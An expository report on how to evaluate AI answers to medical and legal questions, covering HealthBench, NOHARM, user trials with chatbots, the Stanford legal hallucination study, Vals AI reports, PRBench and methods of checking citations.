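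An operator with live traffic can run a simpler check by comparing the suite's score with expert grades of live answers. For example, the weighted score on the suite might be 92%, with a standard error of 1 point, while experts pass 170 of 200 randomly chosen live answers, or 85%. The 7-point gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Either the suite's questions are easier than the public's, or the experts' grading standard differs from the suite's. Grading some live answers with the suite's process would show which. The live questions that the service failed are good candidates for the next version of the suite.

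## Medical evidence from physicians' tests and trials with users

In medicine, an omission can do as much harm as a false statement. If a reply about a urinary infection recommends the right antibiotic but omits the symptoms that mean the patient should come back, someone whose infection is spreading may wait too long. Wrong advice about urgency can be just as dangerous. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe two people who sent chatbots very similar accounts of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

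The right answer also depends on facts that people often leave out. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, used software to analyse 5,000 health conversations and found the patient's age in only 1,030 of them and the patient's gender in 332. Doses and likely causes can depend on both, so a test of a model's medical ability has to give credit for good questions as well as good answers.

### How HealthBench works

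Those 5,000 conversations make up HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, who built the Chinese benchmark ClinConsensus. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the replies using the kind of rubric described earlier.

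Physicians wrote most of the criteria to apply to just one conversation each. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply to many conversations and cover matters such as referring emergencies and asking for missing context. OpenAI used the consensus criteria to check the grader. 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, usually with two physicians per case.

OpenAI reported the result as a macro F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" verdicts and the F1 for "not met" verdicts. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a program that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) notes that the grader agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as agreement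 between physicians.

This check covers only the 34 shared criteria. For the other criteria, the best evidence comes from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation in which two physicians marked the same answers against the case rubrics. They agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.512. Across 78 cases, their scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale where 1 is full marks. HealthBench can still compare models over thousands of conversations, but its score for any single answer is unreliable.

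Model graders scored higher than physicians in one comparison and lower in another. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical models, reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for the physicians on the full set of physician verdicts. On the 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* shares with that set, model graders scored 0.667–0.674 and the physicians 0.728. The larger set deserves more weight, but neither result suggests a big gap between graders and physicians.

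Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of the physicians' disagreements, which occurred in 22.5% of cases. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians changed that rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement was most common on criteria about seeking context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), two of the things that matter most in advice to the public. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to them.

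Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling these gaps in the test conversations. That would probably make the labels more consistent but the test less realistic, because real users often leave such gaps. An operator could instead keep the vague questions and have physicians agree beforehand on what the service should ask. Even then, most of the disagreement would probably remain, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

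### Scores in 2026

OpenAI now publishes results for four versions of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only the shared criteria, on 3,671 conversations. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional is a separate set, released in 2026, of 525 cases in which clinicians consult a model. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September and corrected later that month.

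| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8 | 32.0 | 95.1 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 | 32.7 | 95.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

The five models score within 2.5 points of each other on the original test and within 12.9 points on the Professional version. OpenAI believes the original is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between leading models are too small to distinguish from grading noise, and recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress. This recommendation helps model developers more than operators of public services, because the Professional version tests questions from clinicians.

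OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. It deducts points from answers above 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. On the original test, the rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters. The adjustment is reasonable, since a worried patient may not read a long answer, but it changes whether GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.5 ranks first. Without it, GPT-5.5 would lead by 58.4 to 56.9.

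### Objections to HealthBench

Scores also depend on the grader. *MeditronFO* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 6.4 points lower on the Consensus version than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The gap is about 13 times the spread between the five models in the table, though part of it may come from differences in the answers. Comparing a service's score with a published one is therefore safe only if the same grader marked both. OpenAI wrote the benchmark, supplied the grader and sells the models in the table, so results from other graders are especially valuable.

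*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, criticizes HealthBench because physicians chose its criteria and weights without formally linking them to clinical guidelines or the strength of the evidence. A low score could therefore reflect one physician's preferences. *GAPS* generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines, which makes the reasons for each criterion easier to trace. However, guidelines are less helpful for deciding how to reply to a vague message from a frightened person, which is a large part of what HealthBench tests.

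Its coverage is uneven too. Liu and Liu point out that most of the conversations are synthetic and short, that 85% are in English, and that only 57 of the 674 diseases mentioned are rare. *Mindbench.ai*, a paper about evaluating models for mental healthcare, adds that few cases concern mental health and that clinicians from other fields scored most of those. OpenAI has since addressed this gap with a separate test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

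The most serious weakness for an operator is that an answer can score points for tone, explanation and useful background even if it fails to tell the user to go to hospital.

### NOHARM and the danger of omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark around that danger in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and have since updated it with models from 2026. They started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice about a patient. Physicians picked 149 candidates, changed details that could identify patients, and sent the cases to specialists for approval. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice.

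The researchers then listed the actions a doctor might take in each case. Eight language models suggested 17,278 good and bad actions, and a physician condensed these to 4,249 with the help of two models. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The doctor should do this | Severe, moderate or mild if omitted |
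| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do this | Mild, moderate or severe if done |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it counts as moderate. This is a sensible precaution because one cautious physician cannot make an error count as severe alone, but the benchmark therefore leaves out some errors that two of the three physicians consider severe.

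In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an error of commission, meaning a harmful recommendation, when it suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

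Across 20 prominent language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical literature, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. That ranking may not hold on other tests. A 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* by Vishwanath and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite, reports that general-purpose models outperform specialized clinical tools on medical benchmarks.

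The grader is a chain of Gemini models that extracts the recommended actions from an answer, matches them to the physicians' list and reviews the matches. Its agreement with three physicians averaged a kappa of 0.804, compared with 0.784 among the physicians themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader is strict and often counts an action as omitted when the answer only implies it. Many omissions also involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor asking for a second opinion might plan to handle anyway. The rates therefore estimate the harm that could follow if a doctor treated the answer as complete, and are probably higher than the actual rate of harm.

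They are also less precise than they would be with 1,100 independent test items, because results for variants of the same case were strongly correlated, at 0.5 to 0.85. The full set provides about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases, by the standard formula for clustered samples. At that size, an observed severe-error rate of 2.9% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 7%.

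### What an average score hides

Wu and colleagues' main score weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. Suppose a doctor should take eight actions in a case. Omitting one could cause severe harm, omitting either of two others could cause moderate harm, and omitting any of the remaining five could cause mild harm. The total weight is 24 + 16 + 5, or 45.

| | Share of actions covered | Harm-weighted share | Severe error |
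|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A omits only the most important action | 88% | 47% | Yes |
| Answer B omits all five minor actions | 38% | 89% | No |

An unweighted rubric ranks answer A far higher, although only answer A could seriously injure the patient. HealthBench's physicians can partly correct for this by giving the vital criterion a high weight, up to 10 points.

Wu and colleagues chose the ratio 1:8:24 because small changes to the weights barely altered the ranking of the models, not because of a medical judgment that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. This stability is a good reason to trust the ranking, but the weighted score has no clear meaning for a patient. A severe-error rate is easier to interpret, and an operator can aim to reduce it.

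The clinical tools led on both the weighted score and the severe-error rate, so the two kinds of measure broadly agreed about which systems were best. They differ more in how a weak system compares with giving no advice. No advice would score zero on a rubric, so almost any answer looks like a large improvement. On NOHARM, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system's rate of 24.6% is only a third lower, while the best system's rate of 2.9% is more than 90% lower.

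Similarly, the HealthBench scores of 55.8 to 58.3 in the earlier table leave more than 40% of the points unearned. The average does not show whether answers missed those points by omitting background information or by missing emergencies. An operator can mark the critical criteria in advance, then use the same grading run to report both the average score and the share of answers that fail at least one critical criterion. That share will be much less precise than the average, for the reasons given in the discussion of rare errors.

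### Graders of summaries and of completeness

Model graders have done well on clinical summaries, where the grader can see the source. Croxford and colleagues compared model graders with clinicians on summaries of patients' records, using PDSQI-9, an instrument with nine measures of quality, such as accuracy and thoroughness. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model graders in healthcare, reports that the best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854). This statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between summaries rather than between raters, so 1 would be perfect agreement. The median difference between the grader's scores and the clinicians' was zero.

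At the speeds above, scoring 1,000 summaries would take the grader about 6 hours and a clinician about 167 hours. Croxford and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, teams of models and adding worked examples to the prompt. GPT-4o and some other models performed worse with the examples, so an operator should test such changes before adopting them.

Agreement is lower on some other medical tasks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which the correlation was 0.47 for a panel of model graders and 0.43 between clinicians. Completeness seems particularly hard to judge. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a model grader and two doctors rated answers to patients' questions about their eyes.

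| Kappa | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and senior ophthalmologist | 0.788 | 0.436 |
| Grader and trainee | 0.745 | 0.471 |
| The two doctors | 0.664 | 0.572 |

The grader agreed with each doctor on accuracy more closely than the doctors agreed with each other, but it did worse than the doctors on completeness. It was weakest at catching omissions, which accounted for most of the severe harm in NOHARM. Wu and colleagues' grader probably avoided this weakness because it had a list of the actions an answer should contain. A medical service that wants to automate its checks should therefore have experts write such lists, at least for urgent conditions.

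### When members of the public use a chatbot

None of these tests involve a patient reading the answer. Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

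The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS site. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the relevant conditions. Each group produced 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
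|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The control group did not differ significantly from any of the other groups in choosing the right level of care.

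Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than naming the condition, because someone who goes to hospital in time does not need to know what the condition is called. The study found neither a benefit nor evidence of harm on this measure, but with 600 responses per group, it could easily have missed an improvement of about five points. The models averaged only 56.3% on this task on their own, so even a participant who described everything perfectly and followed the advice would often have chosen wrongly.

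On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% when they were talking to participants, partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only partial information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

An even larger loss, of more than 34 points, then occurred between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Participants were therefore only slightly better at picking the right suggestion than if they had chosen at random. These results suggest that a service could make a fairly simple improvement by giving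 one clear recommendation about where to seek care, with the reason for it, instead of a list of possibilities.

Standard tests did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing examinations. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Replacing participants with language models also worked poorly. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario had no relationship with those of real people. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for user testing, though they can still help an operator find faults in a conversation.

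The study is limited because participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them. People in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic. All three models are also now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

### Doctors with a newer model

In a randomized study from April 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine to write management plans for six NOHARM cases each. Every physician did two cases with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, including AI tools.

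Users in both conditions that allowed AI made better plans than users with conventional resources. The result is more encouraging than Bean and colleagues', but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell why. This study used a newer model, and its users knew which details mattered and could recognize a good suggestion.

Still, some of the same losses occurred. Physicians who used the assistant sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. These physicians scored lower than leading models did alone. If their plans had also included every recommendation from GPT-5.4, the plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the assistant's advice.

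The gap between physicians and models may be smaller than the scores indicate, because the rubric gives credit for comprehensive plans and a busy doctor may not write down routine counselling. But users in both studies failed to use good suggestions, even though the studies involved different models and very different users, so better models alone are unlikely to solve this problem.

### The five-chatbot study in the news

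In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. They judged 19.6% highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). BMJ Open published the paper in April 2026, and Houston (2026) reported the first figure as a fifth in a June article in the Irish Times, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*

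Tiller and colleagues tested chatbots on five subjects in which misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, they modelled the questions on common searches but also designed them to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. People do ask leading questions about cancer cures, but the study is a stress test and cannot show how often chatbots mislead the public.

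The sample is also small. If the 250 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the share of highly problematic answers would run from about 15% to 25%. If the five chatbots tended to fail on the same questions, the effective sample size would be closer to 50, with an interval from 9% to 31%. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports no significant overall difference between the chatbots, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers. With only 50 answers from each chatbot, moderate differences would have been hard to detect.

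PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* reports on chatbots that were already old when it was published, including Gemini 2.0, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. The headline figure is therefore good evidence that some widely available chatbots gave bad answers to leading questions in early 2025, but weak evidence about how accurately a current model would answer an ordinary medical question.

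### Choosing between benchmarks and trials

A benchmark is better for comparing versions of a service, because an operator can run the same questions after every change and trace a lower score to particular answers. It can also reveal dangerous omissions that users would never notice, if it includes a list of critical actions. It cannot show whether people will describe their symptoms properly or act on the advice. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* makes a broader version of this argument. It cites a review of 62 published AI models for COVID-19, an earlier generation of medical software, which found none fit for clinical use, mainly because the training and test data differed and the models lacked advance testing on new patients.

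A randomized trial can show whether a service improves people's decisions compared with what they would otherwise do. Trials take longer than physicians' tests, however, and their results can be out of date by the time they are published. Bean and colleagues, for example, finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. A trial with ten scenarios also provides little evidence about rare conditions. Neither physicians' tests nor these trials measure what happens to patients, which requires monitoring live services.

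Trials with users can require little expert time. Bean and colleagues needed seven doctors to prepare ten scenarios, and software could then mark the answers of any number of participants. They paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, roughly comparable to the $4,000 for 200 expert reviews in the earlier illustration. An operator could reasonably run a small trial before launch and after any major change to how the service talks to users, and rely on a harm-weighted benchmark between trials.

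## Legal evidence from lawyers' tests of research tools

A legal answer has to be right for a particular place and date. The best-known test of legal research tools includes a question about whether the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers in the Sixth Circuit to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The Sixth Circuit is one of the federal appeals courts, most of which cover a group of states. These courts sometimes disagree, so an answer that is correct in the Sixth Circuit may be wrong in another region, and a later decision can make it wrong in the Sixth Circuit too.

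Lawyers also expect an answer to cite its authority. A cited case must exist, support the statement, and still be good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has displaced it on that point. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) reports over 1,700 court cases involving facts, cases or laws made up by AI.

Competent lawyers who rely on the right authorities may still disagree about the answer, because courts have ruled differently or have not decided the point. A test therefore needs graders who can recognize a defensible answer that differs from the reference answer.

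### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested the products in spring 2024 and published their study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. They registered 202 questions in advance, having tried only one of them on any product, so they could not choose questions based on how badly the products answered them.

| Kind of question | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Legal doctrines, what a case decided, bar exam problems |
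| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Disagreements between appeals courts, overturned cases, new developments |
| False premise | 22 | Requests based on a mistake, such as for a case that makes absorbing sunlight theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | Facts such as who wrote an opinion |

Forty questions came word for word from existing sources, half of them from a bar exam course. The researchers wrote or adapted the other 162.

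The researchers tested Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three retrieve legal documents before answering. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4 without document retrieval. They pasted each question into the three products by hand, partly because LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access.

Coders first judged whether an answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it was correct, they checked whether its citations supported its main claims. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or left its main claims uncited. Three people coded the answers, and a fourth did the agreement check described earlier (kappa 0.77) using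 only the written instructions.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), so the legal products did better than a general model with no documents to search. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers instead of cases and statutes, matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it left so many questions without a proper answer. With 202 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and from 27% to 40% for Westlaw.

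The products failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found relevant documents. One Westlaw answer cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held. Another contained the claim that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Because a single false statement made an answer count as a hallucination, longer answers had more chances to fail.

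Magesh and colleagues deliberately made the questions difficult and did not intend the rates as estimates for ordinary use. They wanted to know whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as vendors advertised, and the results show that it had not. The figures are out of date as error rates for products now on sale. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions.

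### How vendors responded

Thomson Reuters responded to the 33% figure by disclosing an internal error rate of 10%, the first it had published, according to Guha, Zhang and colleagues in *There is no free benchmark* (2026). The group, which includes two members of the Stanford team, points out that different questions may explain the gap, but that nobody can tell without knowing how the company built its test.

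Both figures could be right. If a tenth of the company's questions were as hard as Stanford's and the tool failed on 7.5% of the rest, its overall error rate would be about 10%. The company and Stanford may also have defined errors differently. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, which would exclude the *Robers* mistake. LexisNexis had likewise advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues accept only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents.

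Another vendor, Paxton AI, announced over 94% accuracy on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". Guha and colleagues explain that this was a different, much easier test of whether one case explicitly overruled another. Simple programs that only count words get nearly perfect scores on it.

*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a more demanding test that Thomson Reuters ran on its own product, CoCounsel Legal. Experienced attorneys reviewed the product's work on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours, such as writing a memo on possible defences to an antitrust complaint. They preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. This is impressive if the reference answers were good, but the article gives no error rate, and Thomson Reuters wrote the test, chose the tasks and sells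 the product.

### The Vals reports and the lawyer baseline

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published two reports in 2025 that compared legal products with lawyers. The February report covered seven tasks, including summarizing documents, extracting data and marking up contracts. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists four products: CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Oliver. An automated grader compared their work with reference answers. AI beat the lawyers on four of the seven tasks, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025*.

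The October report, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, tested legal research, which is closer to the work of an information service. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Vals AI put each question to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT in July 2025. Lawyers from one US firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked every score of zero.

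The graders scored accuracy (50% of the total), citation quality (40%) and presentation (10%). The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the legal products 78–81%. The lawyers scored 71% on accuracy, according to a press release from Alexi on Business Wire. The legal products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on citations.

These accuracy figures are shares of the available points, not of correct answers. Graders gave 3 points for a correct answer with at most minor omissions, 2 for a correct conclusion with small errors, 1 for a correct conclusion with serious errors, and 0 for a wrong answer. A product would score 80% if it earned 3 points on 80% of questions and 0 on the rest, but also if it earned 3 points on 40% and 2 on the rest, without ever reaching a wrong conclusion. Because of the weights, a correct, well-presented answer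 whose only citation was invented would still get 60% overall, though it would count as a hallucination in the Stanford study.

The lawyers lost points partly because they wrote short answers. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations, they explained the general rule but not the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers had fewer scores of zero overall, so they were not necessarily more likely to be badly wrong. They also did better when a question depended on context. They understood that a question about a "sponsor" and an "unlicensed broker" in California concerned securities and scored 100%. Some AI products took it to be about real estate, and the AI scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

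Each question also named the jurisdiction whose law the products and the lawyers were to search, removing one of the harder parts of legal research. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

Participation was voluntary, and vendors could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the tasks published in February. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the October report included none of the market leaders. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vendors that do well can advertise the result, as Thomson Reuters did with CoCounsel's February scores in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*.

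This rule can make AI products in general look better than they are. If five products scored 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and vendors withdrew those that scored below the lawyers' 69%, the published average would be 75% instead of 70%, and every published product would beat the lawyers. Vendors may have withdrawn for other reasons, but the report cannot show how a typical legal product compares with a lawyer. Its results for the four named products are still useful, though Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

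### Tests of current models

Vals AI's newest legal test, *Legal Research Bench* (updated on 5 November 2026), evaluates language models instead of vendors' products. Each model gets the same tools, including web search and a case-law database, and up to three hours per question. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and a rubric of about nine required points for each. An answer passes only if it contains every required point.

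Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.8% of the 208 private questions. Three other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 Max, passed 55.3%, one question fewer. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the leader runs from about 49% to 63%, so the order of the top models means little. The models differ much more clearly in cost. Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23.06.

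These scores are low partly because the standard is so strict that an answer can earn over 80% of the rubric points and still fail. The lawyers' short answers in the 2025 report would probably have failed it often too. The top model scored 88.6% on the older *LegalBench* in October 2026, but most of those tasks supply the text to analyse, so the model does not have to find the law.

Across all the models, the average pass rate was 49% on health law, 26% on immigration and 16% on family law. The public often needs help with immigration and family law, but the test has only 11 questions on the first and 22 on the second. Models did worst when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities, passing 21% of those questions compared with 28% overall. They passed 27% of questions about whether a rule was still valid.

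GPT-5.4 grades the answers. It agreed with the majority of three experts 87.4% of the time, while individual experts averaged 83.4%. However, an answer must cover every required point to pass, so small grading errors add up. If the grader wrongly failed 2% of the points that answers had covered, and these errors were independent, an answer that covered all ten required points would fail about 18% of the time. The agreement figure doesn't show how often the grader fails complete answers.

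PRBench, whose scoring rules appeared earlier, gives partial credit. Its 500 legal and 600 financial questions were written by 182 professionals and cover 114 countries. Nearly half of the legal questions take the viewpoint of a non-expert user, which makes them more relevant to a public service. The legal rubrics contain 9,092 criteria. Across both fields, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed.

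To choose a grader, Akyürek and colleagues had three models and two experts mark GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. Average agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.605 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. They chose o4-mini because it cost less. It still grades answers for the leaderboard, although the check covered answers from only two models, both from 2025.

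In November 2025, the best score on PRBench's full legal set was 0.50. By December 2026, Scale AI, which created PRBench, listed Muse Spark 1.3 first with 61.2 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 58.8. Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.0, the same as GPT-5 from 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1. One possible reason is that rubrics tend to favour longer answers, as with HealthBench.

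PRBench is a poor test of whether a model's citations are reliable, because its questions are designed to be answerable by reasoning alone. On the hardest legal questions, web search raised o3's score from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. Models that did worse with search did so mainly because they relied too much on what they found instead of writing a coherent answer.

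### False citations and unsupported claims

A program can check a citation in three ways. It can look up the case in a database and compare the name, court and year. It can search the opinion for any words the answer quotes. It can also consult a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case.

The first two checks are reliable if the database is complete. The third needs more care because a red flag in Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the answer relies on. Guha and colleagues also cite a study that found significant disagreement and "egregious errors" across vendors' citators.

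None of these checks establishes whether the case supports the claim. One question in the Stanford test was about the equity clean-up doctrine, which allows a court that is already deciding a claim for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction, to decide the related legal claims as well. Lexis+ AI wrongly said that the doctrine bars people who have acted in bad faith, and cited *EEOC v. Recruit U.S.A.*, a real case that discusses the separate "clean hands" doctrine. Another tool might describe the clean-up doctrine correctly but cite *Marlow v. Teasdale*, a case invented for this example.

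| Check | *Marlow v. Teasdale* (invented) | *EEOC v. Recruit U.S.A.* (real but irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| Program: does the case exist? | No, so the citation fails | Yes |
| Program: do quoted words match? | No opinion to search | A match would show only that the words are in the case |
| Program: have later courts overruled it? | No record | Whatever the result, it would not reveal the error |
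| Lawyer: does the case support the claim? | No, because there is no case | No, it concerns a different doctrine |
| Lawyer: is the claim true? | Yes, and it needs a real authority | No |

The program catches the false citation in seconds, even though that answer states the law correctly, but it passes the citation in the answer that would mislead anyone who relied on it about the law. Alexander similarly argues that a real case attached to the wrong claim can be more dangerous than an invented one, because everything about it looks credible.

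A model grader that reads the opinion could probably catch the clean-up mistake by checking groundedness. Some errors are harder to catch. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court wrote that the defendant had announced it would recognize users' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool wrongly attributed that recognition to the court. Most of the words match, so a grader that does not distinguish the court from the defendant would pass the answer. Lawyers should therefore check a random sample of the citations that pass, as well as those the grader flags.

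A citation checker can also miss an error when the statement containing it has no citation. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on overruled cases without citing them. They suspect that it added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a red flag. In one answer, an exception to the clean-up doctrine came from a Missouri ruling that the state's supreme court later overruled. An operator should therefore have the software list legal statements that lack a citation, and report them separately from invented cases and unsupported claims.

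### Testing products that change every month

The products, especially Lexis+ AI, changed while the Stanford researchers were testing them. The researchers could not tell whether the changes came from a new language model or the vendor's own engineering. Vals AI published its legal research results three months after collecting the answers. Models have also improved quickly since. On *Legal Research Bench*, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026 passes 20.7% of the questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon passes 55.8%.

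A single test can disprove a claim that a product never hallucinates, and the questions the product got wrong can be reused to test later versions. The test cannot measure the error rate of a product that has since changed. It also cannot show that the vendor has solved the underlying problem, because the vendor can correct the published mistakes and leave similar ones in place.

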